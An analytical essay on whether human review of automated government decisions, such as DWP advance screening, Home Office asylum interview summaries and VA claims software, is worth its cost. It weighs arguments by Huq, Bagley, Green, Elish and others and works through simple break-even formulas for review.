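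This argument depends least on careful case review. An official who approves 400 routine files a day without much thought could still refuse to work through a list of the government's critics, but only if they can see that it is such a list. If the government hides the same targeting in the weights of a risk model, the files arrive one at a time and each looks ordinary. DWP's employees, for instance, cannot object to a model they do not know about.

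### Keeping the skill to take over

When an automated system fails, people have to decide the cases, but they lose skills they don't use. Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) noted in *Ironies of Automation*, an essay on industrial control rooms, that an operator who has only monitored an automated process may be out of practice when it goes wrong and needs manual control. By the same reasoning, a welfare agency whose staff no longer decide claims may be unable to switch off a faulty system because no one can do its work. Some staff should therefore keep deciding cases, even while the system works well.

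Agencies can lose staff as well as skill. Citron reports that Florida cut the workforce of its Department of Children and Family Services by 43% after automating public benefits, and that Texas expected to shed 60% of its eligibility workers within two years. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, describes mass layoffs in the US federal civil service alongside rapid deployment of AI. It also cites a state agency's claim that its system "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules". Staff who do not know those rules cannot tell when the system has learned one wrongly. In the Arkansas case, the agency and its partners admitted in court that they had missed errors that the disabled residents found, and that they often lacked the expertise to find them.

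The best objection is that case review may be a poor way to keep a skill, because checking an answer that is already on the screen is different from working one out. Governments also often give up old skills. They could keep this one with a small expert team and regular exercises, as they do for other emergencies, which would cost much less than reviewing every case.

The objection is right about the method, but a small team could not replace a large system for long. In 2024–25 DWP granted about 5,600 advances every working day. If its automated controls failed, the employees who now review only some requests would have to handle all of them. They would at least have practice at deciding for themselves, because they judge each file without seeing the model's score. An agency that shows its staff the score could get a similar benefit by having them decide a random share of cases without it.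 This argument therefore requires only that people really decide some cases, whether or not they are correcting the machine.

### Huq's objection to a right to a human decision

Catherine Taylor of Arkansas applied for federal housing assistance and failed an automated background check that had mistakenly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one person took the trouble to look into the result. Huq, who takes the story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, argues that it is not an ideal case for giving everyone a right to a human decision, although it seems to be one.

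If everyone could appeal to a person, Huq writes, people the machine had rightly refused would appeal as well as those it had wronged. Wealth and education would affect who appealed, and a reviewer would have no easy way to tell honest claimants from dishonest ones. Suppose a machine refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly, and 40 of those 50 appeal, along with 200 of the people it rightly refused. A reviewer who gets four in five cases right corrects 32 errors but makes 40 new ones, raising the total from 50 to 58. Huq adds that in several studies of criminal risk scores, professionals who overrode the score made predictions less accurate. Correcting cases one at a time can also delay fixing the system. He suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

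Others have since moved in the same direction. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* endorses Huq's conclusion. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) finds that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR has failed on all counts, from accuracy to dignity, and wants the law to support human agency by other means, either alongside a human in the loop or instead of one.

The objection is strong against a right to have a person recheck every automated decision. It is weaker against a hearing for people who have lost something, because wrongly refusing a benefit and wrongly granting one are not equally harmful. In the example above, review is worth having, staff costs aside, if wrongly refusing someone housing is more than 1.25 times as harmful as wrongly granting it. Huq is right that wrong grants also harm people, since the money could have gone to someone in need.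 But that ratio would probably be acceptable in most welfare systems for people who might otherwise have nowhere to live.

A claimant would also struggle to enforce a right to a well-calibrated machine. Taylor could show that her own record was wrong, but to show that the system was badly calibrated, she would have needed error rates for thousands of other people, which agencies often do not disclose. Huq concedes that individual reviews may help diagnose faults in a system, which is similar to Citron's reason for counting future cases.

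His proposal is also narrower than it may seem. He limits it to high-volume decisions with enough past data to predict from, and excludes those with an ethical component. Writing in 2020, he saw no prospect of machines making ethical decisions effectively. Tools like Nevada's now recommend rulings in contested cases, so technical limits no longer prevent governments from using machines in such decisions, and governments have to choose whether to do so.

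Huq doubts that an individual right to a human decision can do much about concentrated power, because scattered and vulnerable people are unlikely to use it together. But he accepts that keeping a human role in operating armed drones might limit their use, and that human decision-makers can be a useful part of an institution's design. The argument about orders that need many people to carry them out depends only on these points, because it concerns which steps the state must staff with people who can refuse, whether or not any citizen asks for a human decision.

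## The case for removing review, and what review costs

Huq's doubts about review concern reviewers' errors, but review also causes delay, even when reviewers make no mistakes. While an official checks one file, people with other files wait. Those who would remove routine review argue that its defenders count the errors it prevents and ignore this delay.

### Procedure and legitimacy

American lawyers usually defend strict procedure by arguing that it makes the great power of unelected agencies more acceptable and stops private interests from capturing them. In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that both claims are exaggerated. He accepts that procedure can help with legitimacy and capture, but less directly than lawyers assume, and he thinks it can make both problems worse. For example, a company with good lawyers can use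 each compulsory step to delay a rule it dislikes, and an agency that takes years to act gives the public little reason to respect it.

Bagley writes in the article and in a Notice & Comment blog post, *The Procedure Fetish*, that Republican politicians have pushed bills that add procedure because they know it will hamper federal agencies. Many people on the left want agencies to do more, but he fears that they help the other side by defending procedure. In an essay for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, he proposes judging the administrative state's legitimacy by how well it works. Stone and Mittelstadt would disagree, because they think good performance cannot replace a mandate.

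Bagley's examples concern how agencies make regulations, where companies often gain from delay. In a benefits case, delay usually harms the applicant, so his argument seems even stronger there. But review might also save the applicant from a wrong refusal.

### Machines and real officials

In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai argue that an agency should compare a digital system with the officials it has, not with an ideal official. Human decision-making, they say, also works through algorithms, and these have well-known faults. People tire, forget, hold biases and go along with their colleagues. For example, a system that gets 5% of cases wrong would be an improvement on staff who get 15% wrong.

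This is the right comparison for an agency choosing between software and unaided staff. But removing review means choosing software alone over software checked by staff. Suppose the software gets 5% of cases wrong, and reviewers who see its output reduce that to 4%. Even though the software is much more accurate than unaided staff, removing the reviewers would add ten errors per 1,000 cases. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the reviewers cost and how serious the errors are.

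### Oversight that relies less on procedure

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, explains why procedure accumulates. Governments need experts to deal with complicated problems, but courts, legislatures and the public cannot easily judge what experts do. Courts have therefore tended to check whether an agency kept a record, gave reasons and followed the required steps. Each new requirement made some decision easier to review, but together they made government slower and harder to understand. Caputo calls the resulting delay, expense and defensive paperwork for agencies and the public a "scrutability tax". He gives the example of the recent American revision of the limit on fine particles in the air. Changing that one number took three years, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page preamble.

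Caputo thinks AI could reduce this tax, because judges, legislators and citizens could use it to search a large record and find the assumptions on which a decision depends. He would also change the law on agencies' own use of AI in three ways:

- Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system they use in a decision, covering its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions.
- An update that in effect amends the rule a system applies would require new procedure.
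- Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems to set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy.

He expects this to cost less overall, since an agency can often reuse one evaluation across many decisions. If staff spend 15 minutes reviewing each of 100,000 files, the work takes 25,000 hours, and twice as many files would take twice as long. An audit that takes 5,000 hours works out to three minutes per file, and less as the number of files grows.

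Caputo says that agencies would still need testing specific to each field, monitoring and legal safeguards, rather than trusting AI systems as they come. His three proposals mainly concern what courts should examine, so an agency could adopt them all and still have a caseworker read every refusal.

### What a wait costs the applicant

Delay can do harm that a later payment does not repair. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) usually backdates disability compensation to the date of the claim, so a slow decision seldom reduces the total. But the back payment does not undo an eviction or cover the interest on a loan taken out while waiting. Delay does the most harm to people without savings, whom many benefits are meant to help.

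The War Horse, a news organisation that covers the military, reports that VA decided a claim from Chip, a Vietnam veteran, in a month and a half. The decision raised his monthly payment by $2,000. At the January 2025 average of 141 days, he would have waited about three months longer for the money.

A wrong refusal also causes a delay, usually a longer one. John Cordle, a Navy veteran, filed a claim in 2022 for sleep disorders. VA denied it three times before the Board of Veterans' Appeals approved it after a review in late 2025. The approval was worth another $1,400 a month.

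Removing a review step therefore shortens the wait for everyone, but lengthens it for people whom the review would have saved from a wrong refusal. Review reduces the total time people spend waiting if

*e* × *A* > *d*

where *d* is the number of days that review adds to every case, *e* is the share of cases in which it prevents a wrong refusal, and *A* is the number of days it takes to reverse one. In April 2025, according to EIN, a British source of immigration law news, asylum appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average. If *A* is 350 days, a review that adds a week to every case breaks even when it prevents one wrong refusal in 50 cases. If it prevents only one in 1,000, it is worth about eight hours of delay.

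This calculation somewhat understates the case for review. It assumes everyone wrongly refused will appeal and win, but some people give up and never get what they were owed. It also treats an extra week's wait for each of 50 people as equal to an extra 50 weeks' wait for one person, though most people would think the 50-week wait much worse.

### Minutes saved on asylum cases

The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, has measured how much time AI saves its asylum caseworkers. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools piloted between May and December 2024. One summarises interview transcripts, which can be 50 pages or longer. The other finds and summarises official information about the applicant's country.

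| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Signs of error | Specialists removed 9% of summaries before use | 5% of surveyed users were not confident in its accuracy |
| Effect on decision quality | None found in a sample | None found in a sample |

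The tool saved 23 minutes, or 32%, so reading a transcript took about 72 minutes without it and 49 with it. Caseworkers logged these times themselves, and the Home Office chose offices that were available rather than typical ones.

The figure also covers only the caseworkers' time. Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed any that were inaccurate or incomplete. The finding that decisions did not get worse therefore applies to summaries that had already passed human review.

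Ordinary use has no such screen. The Home Office gave the summary tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by Open Rights Group, which campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, draws on ministers' answers and freedom of information requests. It reports that experts checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July and found a higher error rate than in the pilot. In one set of checks, 45 of 203 summaries (22%) failed, according to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026). The Home Office has published neither its marking form nor its sampling results. A summary that failed in 2026 might have passed in the pilot, and the 203 might not be typical.

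Ministers answer that the summary does not replace the evidence. In *Asylum* (2026), a Home Office reply to a parliamentary question, the minister Alex Norris said that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. Caseworkers who do this have a good chance of noticing a mistake in the summary.

But if caseworkers still read everything, it is not obvious how the tool saves them 23 minutes. Users in the pilot said that it refreshed their memory and told them quickly what the claim was about, which would be a real saving. But some may instead be reading the transcript less carefully, in which case the agency has saved time by reviewing less. A time log cannot distinguish between these explanations. Open Rights Group's *How AI in asylum decision-making drives failure and cost* adds that writing a summary helps officials to order their thoughts. If so, the tool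 takes over part of the deciding as well as the preparation.

### Too few people to review

Some officials want less review because they no longer have the staff to do it. Caputo points out that the US government is cutting its expert workforce while its agencies report 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact. Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department called a human in the loop "untenable" in October 2026 while discussing such cuts, which had also left his department short of contract support.

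Rojas would not let agents run unattended everywhere. According to Will, he would require a good risk management framework, an analysis of the agency's networks and a "demilitarized zone" (a separate part of the network that shields internal systems from outside traffic). Rojas said the approach needed thinking that his department was "still trying to develop", and he called for regulation of AI. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping humans in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a gun to a child, since whoever hands it over is still responsible for the consequences.

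Rojas works in IT security and did not mention decisions about benefits. His limits suit that work because they restrict what an agent can reach and damage, but an agent with minimal privileges on a well-monitored network can still wrongly refuse a farmer a loan. A staff shortage also does not show that review was useless. An agency that can review only a tenth of its decisions has a reason to choose that tenth carefully.

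AI may free some staff time for review. Gray Barrett, a State Department official, estimated that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week on average. That is 5% of a 40-hour week, which would not make up for deep staff cuts.

### Speed and errors in veterans' claims

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is a good test of whether a government can speed up decisions without making them worse. It paid more than $195 billion in disability compensation to 6.9 million veterans and family members in the 2025 financial year, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony from the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

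VA officials told a House committee in April 2026 that AI has sped up claims processing and that people still decide the claims, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026). Margarita Devlin, a senior benefits official, said the average claim took 81 days, down from 141 in January 2025. A tool called Automated Decision Support collects the evidence and shows an employee which conditions for a benefit a veteran meets. For a Navy veteran, it might check dates of service and whether the ship came within 12 nautical miles of certain areas. Devlin said the AI makes no decisions and "will not deny a claim".

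Paul Shute, who used to direct VA's benefits automation, told The War Horse that making the decision is one of the quickest steps in a claim. FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that 80% of VA's 600,000 pending claims were still waiting for evidence in July 2026. If Shute is right, faster claims processing is little evidence about the effect of removing human review, because the human decision was not the slow step. VA has indefinitely paused a plan for software that would propose a disability rating for staff to approve.

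The speed is also not due to AI alone. VA added more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, and in 2025 it raised compulsory overtime from 20 to 25 hours a month. The backlog of claims waiting more than 125 days fell from over 400,000 in 2024 to about 70,000.

Officials and their critics also disagree about accuracy, partly because they use different measures. Devlin told the committee that accuracy was over 94%, the highest in two years. Representative Tim Kennedy replied that it was 83.31%. Devlin was counting medical issues, while Kennedy was counting whole claims, which are wrong if VA gets any issue in them wrong. The two figures can both be right. If a claim has three issues and VA decides each one correctly 94% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole claim right 0.94³, or about 83%, of the time. VA prefers the first figure because it shows where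 the errors are, but the second is closer to what matters to a veteran with three conditions.

Measured speed and accuracy have both improved since 2024, which supports the view that faster processing need not reduce accuracy. NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* reports that the share of claims without errors rose from a low of about 79% in 2024 to about 83%. But VA does the checking itself. Lisa Van Haeren, who directs audits at VA's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), the department's internal watchdog, told NOTUS that VA uses a limited checklist and that her office finds more errors.

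Requests for a second look have risen too. The number of pending "higher-level reviews", in which VA reconsiders a claim before any appeal to the Board, has doubled since January 2025. Elizabeth Curda of the GAO told The War Horse that appeals have tended to rise when the backlog falls, because hurried staff are more likely to deny a claim or make a mistake. Devlin said that the appeal rate had stayed at about 11%, although the total had gone up. If so, some of the increase comes from VA making more decisions. Many more veterans are now waiting for a second answer, but the number pending also depends on how quickly VA works through the reviews, so it is not a direct measure of how good the decisions are. Employees told NOTUS that the clock restarts when a veteran appeals, so the backlog figure leaves out the time already spent waiting.

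VA's denial rate also rose, from 35% in the 2024 financial year to 39% in the last quarter of 2025. In that quarter VA completed nearly 30,000 more claims than in the same period two years earlier, but granted 9,000 fewer. A change in the kinds of claims veterans filed could explain part of the rise in denials, though employees blamed pressure to finish cases.

It is unclear how far AI is responsible for the errors. The employees who spoke to NOTUS mostly blamed quotas and overtime. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports that others blamed the software, complaining that its mistakes can delay or deny benefits. Jason Anderson, a former claims rater, told The War Horse that the tool helped him finish more claims but was "hit or miss", and that he often had to find what it had overlooked. Quotas make such omissions more dangerous because employees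 in a hurry have less time to look for them.

### Claims that no person decides

VA has removed people from some decisions, though not from disability claims. Since May 2020 it has phased in software for claims by the survivors of veterans whose deaths were connected to their service. The software extracts data from death certificates and applications and applies fixed rules. If the rules allow, it grants the monthly benefit and writes the letter without staff involvement. It never refuses a claim, and sends those it can't grant to staff.

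VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined two samples of 80 decisions, drawn from about 8,100 grants that software made in the year to August 2024. The evidence supported most of the grants. At least 2% had errors that led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million in total. Nearly all had a legal or procedural defect, usually in the explanation. In at least 7,000, VA did not properly notify survivors of findings in their favour, which bind VA in later decisions.

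These results are fairly encouraging for people who want to remove review, because most survivors who received the benefit were entitled to it and the software denied no claims. But even an approval can harm the applicant. In some cases the software set the wrong start date or failed to pay a disabled spouse the extra amount for a caregiver.

In April 2020, before the rollout began, a VA analyst reported the most common defect, which was that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. VA closed the report that month without acting on it, and in late 2025 VA OIG was still finding similar errors. Because the analyst had already found the problem, another reviewer might have changed nothing. VA needed someone with the authority to stop the release until the software was fixed.

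VA OIG did not take a matching sample of decisions by staff, so its figures cannot show whether staff would have done better. VA officials said that staff often left out the long explanation that the rules then required. VA OIG found the same defect in the automated decisions. Coglianese and Lai's comparison would require auditors to apply the same checklist to staff and automated decisions, but VA used a less demanding one for the automated decisions, which it has agreed to revise.

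### Whose time the agency saves

An agency can save its own time by shifting work to the applicant. Tom Barrett, the Republican who chaired the July hearing, said that veterans have to become "their own private detectives, couriers, and administrators". Software that finds service records reduces this work for both the veteran and VA. Removing a check that would have caught a missed medical report saves VA perhaps half an hour, but the veteran then has to work out from the refusal letter what went wrong, ask for another review, and perhaps pay a lawyer.

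Paul Rushing, an Army veteran, told NOTUS that VA's refusal cited a doctor's opinion on a question the doctor had never considered, and mentioned medical problems Rushing did not have. He sent new evidence in July 2026, and VA refused him again within days without assessing it. VA would count both refusals as fast decisions in its statistics.

The case for removing friction is strongest where a step takes up the applicant's time and prevents few errors. DWP's old requirement that everyone attend an appointment before getting an advance may have been such a step. The case is weaker for checks that agency staff carry out on papers they already have. For example, the Veterans of Foreign Wars, an American veterans' organisation, asks in *PACT Act Implementation* for a qualified employee to review any AI-assisted work before VA issues a decision. This would slow claims down, but veterans would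 not have to fill in another form.

### What the saved time must cover

People who want to remove review have to show that the time saved would not be later lost to appeals and corrections. In the asylum pilot, the summary tool saves 23 minutes a case, or about 383 hours per 1,000 cases. If correcting one wrong refusal took 20 hours of work by officials, lawyers and judges, 20 extra wrong refusals per 1,000 cases (2%) would use up all the time saved, even without counting the harm to applicants.

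The pilot was much too small to rule out an increase of that size. If 10% of decisions fail a quality check without the summary tool, a study needs nearly 4,000 cases in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 12% with it. The Home Office logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without, and checked the quality of only some of them.

VA decides enough claims to run a proper test. It could process a random share without the tool and follow both groups from first application to last decision, counting second reviews, appeals and the hours staff spend on each. For survivors' claims, it could have staff decide a random share of those the software would have granted, and ask VA OIG to check both groups against the same list.

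## The case that case-by-case review is a false safeguard

The VA and the Home Office would run such tests on tools they already use, while Green would make agencies produce the evidence before they adopt a tool. He does not want to leave the decisions to machines, but he thinks that requiring a person to check each one protects people much less than legislators assume and makes it easier for governments to adopt systems they should have rejected.

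### Why Green thinks the requirement does harm

Green first claims that people cannot reliably do what oversight policies require of them. An agency can satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions with a token reviewer. Policies that preserve officials' discretion rely on them to override the machine when it is wrong, but most of the experiments Green cites found that people are bad at judging when it is wrong. Policies that call for "meaningful" review often also call for giving reviewers explanations, but he cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong outputs more. He acknowledges one contrary evaluation, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their tool's errors.

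Green also doubts review for a more general reason. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, and he argues that judging whether a prediction is good is harder than making one. This argument is strong when the reviewer sees the same information as the software, but weaker when the reviewer has information the software lacks. For example, a nurse who visits an amputee at home can notice that the software has treated a missing foot as a healthy one, without being a better forecaster than the software.

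Green's second claim is that the requirement gives people false reassurance. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin case on risk scores in sentencing, the court doubted the accuracy of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and whether using it respected due process. It allowed judges to consult the scores as long as they kept their discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so courts have no reason to use one that may not change any. In his view, a court that did not trust the tool should have kept it away from judges until it was better. Similarly, if staff often have to override a system because it is unreliable, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

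Green's evidence for this second claim is mainly rulings and public statements, which show that judges and officials cite human review when they defend a system. It is harder to know whether an agency would have dropped the system if it could not have promised review. The Wisconsin case comes closest to showing this, because the court made judges' discretion a condition of using the scores.

### Who takes the blame

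Requiring review also affects who is held responsible for a mistake. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. Green reports that all three companies behind the system blamed the officers for investigating badly. The police chief also blamed them, saying "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and noting that the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline. Yet the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders, not the detective, had decided to use it.

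*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in the detective's position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and the technology keeps its reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The operators had shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full. A pipe that clogged had been causing trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

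Operators do not always get the blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. Elish attributes this partly to timing, because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also could learn that the machine had malfunctioned only from patients who felt pain.

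If Elish is right, a caseworker is most exposed to blame after a sudden public failure, such as the death of a child whom a tool had scored as low-risk. Wrong benefit refusals usually come to light slowly, through appeals and audits, and by then the pattern may point to the software. Elish is writing about how the press and the public assign blame, not about legal liability, although she thinks public blame can influence liability.

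### What Green would do instead

Green would require an agency to complete two stages before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. In the first, the agency must justify its plan in a written report. The report must start with whether the use is acceptable at all, since Green thinks governments should ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate the algorithm is. If the use is acceptable, the algorithm's role depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. To be considered trustworthy, an algorithm must have passed rigorous tests on the task in question, and outsiders must be able to examine its source code, training data and development. Algorithms used in higher-stakes decisions must meet a higher standard of trustworthiness.

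| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm involved only as far as research shows a benefit | People decide without the algorithm |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm involved only as far as research shows a benefit |

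If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency also has to show that the combination works. Developers would first test it in a laboratory on members of the public, which is quick, and then on the kind of officials who would use the algorithm. The agency could go ahead only if these experiments suggested that the algorithm improved people's decisions and that people could do the oversight expected of them. It would also have to keep monitoring the system in use, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

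In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or a democratically accountable body decides whether to approve it. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments can use surveillance technology only after a public meeting and the council's approval. Federal agencies could use notice and comment, in which they publish a proposed regulation, invite comments and respond to them.

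Green's proposal is very different from Rojas's, which would remove review. Green would let an algorithm decide mostly alone in only one of the four situations in the table, and only after the agency had published its tests and won approval. People would still make the decisions in the other three. An agency that could not show that its reviewers were effective would have to keep its staff instead of using the software.

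The rules would be hard for fraud models to meet. Green would treat DWP's secrecy about its advances model as a reason not to trust it, and a model that works only as long as claimants do not understand it might never qualify.

### Deciding what the person is for

An agency cannot show that its reviewers are effective until it has decided what they are supposed to do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) criticizes legislators for rarely specifying this. It also describes a common mistake, the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Legislators assume that adding a person to a machine will combine the strengths of both. It can also combine their weaknesses, for example if a biased reviewer makes a consistent system inconsistent, and the handover between them creates another opportunity for mistakes.

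"Humans in the Loop" lists nine roles a person may serve. Five concern the particular decision: correcting errors, taking over when the system fails, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the person affected, and taking responsibility. The other four have less to do with it: slowing the process down, preserving a job, helping people use the software, and showing that somebody has done something about the risk.

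Reviewers need different powers depending on their role. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who explains decisions must understand how the machine reached them but does not need the power to change them, and one who is there to take the blame only has to be present.

Reviewers may also be afraid to use the authority they formally have. Many American states require doctors to consult software that scores a patient's risk before they prescribe controlled drugs such as opioids. The company behind one such score, NarxCare, insists that the score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis. Researchers worry that the software wrongly flags cancer patients as people who go from doctor to doctor to collect drugs, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing.

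Crootof and colleagues would regulate the person and the machine together, as American rail regulators do. Designers of automatic train controls must give operators enough warning before they have to act, and use no more than seven colours in their displays. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so they can later compare them with experience. A benefits agency could copy this last rule at little expense by recording that it expects reviewers to catch, say, half of all wrong refusals, and then checking whether they do. But rail regulators have a simple aim, to prevent accidents, and Crootof and colleagues concede that it is much harder to measure whether a reviewer has protected someone's rights or dignity.

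Green's tests have the same problem. He lets each agency define a better decision, but he usually measures accuracy and fairness. A hearing officer who gives a claimant reasons, or an official who would refuse to work through a list of the government's critics, might improve neither. An agency that has stated in advance what these officials are for is less likely to remove them for failing a test of accuracy or fairness.

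### When the machine does the analysis

Green wrote before ChatGPT's release, mostly about tools that produce a score or a match. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that general-purpose AI, built on large language models, makes case review even harder. Their main example is policing.

With a narrow tool, the person and the machine do different jobs. A model might estimate the risk that someone will reoffend, with an error rate that researchers have measured. The officer considers whether the score makes sense given everything else the police know, and then decides, without checking the calculation. General-purpose AI can also do the officer's part of the work, by reading the witness statements and writing the analysis. To check that analysis, the officer has to know the correct answer already or work it out from the statements, so the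 software saves no work.

If a task takes *T* hours without the tool and checking the tool's output takes *v* hours, the tool saves

*T* − *v*

Relins and Birks in effect argue that fully checking this kind of work takes about as long as doing it, so *v* is close to *T* and the saving is close to zero. An agency can save the full *T* hours only if it checks nothing.

A quick read is a poor substitute for a full check because AI-generated text is fluent and looks well reasoned even when it is wrong. Reserving full checks for high-stakes uses doesn't solve the problem, since an agency may not know in advance which uses those are. Relins and Birks give the example of an incident summary that seems routine until a supervisor uses it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety.

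### Cheaper ways to check

Checking is sometimes much quicker than doing the work, in which case *v* is smaller than *T*. If every sentence in an asylum interview summary linked to the passage it came from, a caseworker could check each one without reading the whole transcript. This would catch false statements, but not omissions. If the summary left out a death threat, there would be no sentence to check, and the caseworker would find the threat only by reading the transcript.

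Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce overreliance on AI mainly when using them takes less effort than doing the task unaided, and when people have a reason to look for mistakes. Links to the transcript could meet the first condition, and a manager who gives caseworkers time to use them could help with the second. However, Spatola reports from his own research that people who received direct answers came to rely on them more, and later missed even obvious errors. Caseworkers might therefore stop following the links after a few months of good summaries.

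An agency could also redo a random sample in full. Reading 50 transcripts without the summary tool, at 72 minutes each, would take 60 of the 383 hours the tool saves over 1,000 asylum cases. If five of the 50 summaries were seriously wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from 3% to 22%. That range is too wide to compare two versions of the tool, but it would show that the Home Office had a problem.

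The sample would not help applicants whose incorrect summaries were among the other 950. Sampling therefore does not refute Relins and Birks, whose argument is about checking every output. It instead uses a few careful reviews to measure the system, which is closer to what Green wants.

A second AI model could compare every summary with its transcript and send doubtful ones to a person. If 10% of summaries were wrong and the second model caught four-fifths of them, 2% would get through, and staff would read only the transcripts it flagged. But two models trained on similar text may miss the same errors, and the agency can learn how often this happens only by having people redo a sample. Relins and Birks would add that there is often no agreed standard for a good analysis. This matters more for an intelligence assessment than for an interview summary, since two experienced caseworkers could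 probably agree that a summary had left out the reason the applicant fled.

### Whether approval would work better

Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers can establish how it behaves in particular police tasks. An independent body would decide when the evidence was good enough. It could suspend permission when a supplier changed the model, since test results for one version may not hold for the next. Relins and Birks warn that the body must be independent of suppliers, police forces and the government, which all have reasons to want a favourable finding. Otherwise, the result may be a regime that "safety-washes" decisions others have already made.

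Green's proposal faces the same danger. He wants evidence that human review works before anyone relies on it, but he does not ask for the same evidence about public approval. He admits that securing real public participation "remains an open challenge". Councillors who depend on a department's own report may approve whatever the department wants. A single body examining all 445 high-impact uses of AI in US agencies within a year would have to handle nearly two every working day. Notice and comment could take much longer, as it did for the limit on fine particles in Caputo's example.

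An agency has far fewer models to approve than cases to review. DWP handles thousands of requests for advances every working day but screens them with one model, so it could spend months examining that model. But a mistake in approving the model affects every later request, not just one claimant as a reviewer's mistake does. A claimant also can't learn from the model's approval why DWP refused her request, so she would still need someone to hear her appeal.

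Agencies could test both case-by-case review and the bodies that approve systems. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the EU's AI Act, still regards human oversight as necessary, but recommends stress testing and controls built into an organisation's structure instead of approval after the fact. To test case review, an agency could add files with known mistakes to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. To test an approval body, an auditor could submit a report on an invented system, with test results that do not support the report's conclusions. If the body approved the system, it too would be approving without proper scrutiny.

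## How review turns into routine approval

Reviewers who aren't lazy can still end up approving almost everything, because careful checking often finds so few errors. Suppose an agency's software produces 1,000 outputs, of which 2% are wrong, and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors by spending 20 minutes on each output but only 10% by spending two minutes.

| | Careful review | Glance |
| --- | --- | --- |
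| Time for 1,000 outputs | 333 hours | 33 hours |
| Errors caught if 2% of outputs are wrong | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Errors caught if 0.2% of outputs are wrong | 1.4 of 2 | 0.2 of 2 |

When 2% of outputs are wrong, careful review takes 300 more hours than glancing and catches 12 more errors, or one for every 25 hours. If the agency's software improves and the error rate falls to 0.2%, the extra 300 hours yield only 1.2 more errors, or one for every 250 hours. A careful reviewer working 40 hours a week would then find about one error every six weeks, and a manager who has to cut costs may well ask for quicker reviews.

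### When review adds more errors than it removes

The table leaves out false overrides. Suppose careful reviewers also reject 1% of the correct outputs. If 2% of 1,000 outputs are wrong, they fix 14 errors and spoil about 10 correct outputs, so review still improves the results slightly. If only 0.2% are wrong, they fix 1.4 errors and still spoil about 10 correct outputs, so the agency would make fewer mistakes without review.

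Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they spoil. Review fixes more than it spoils if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

The two sides are equal at the break-even error rate:

*e* = *f* / (*d* + *f*)

In the example, careful review makes the results worse if the software's error rate is below 0.01 / 0.71, or about 1.4%.

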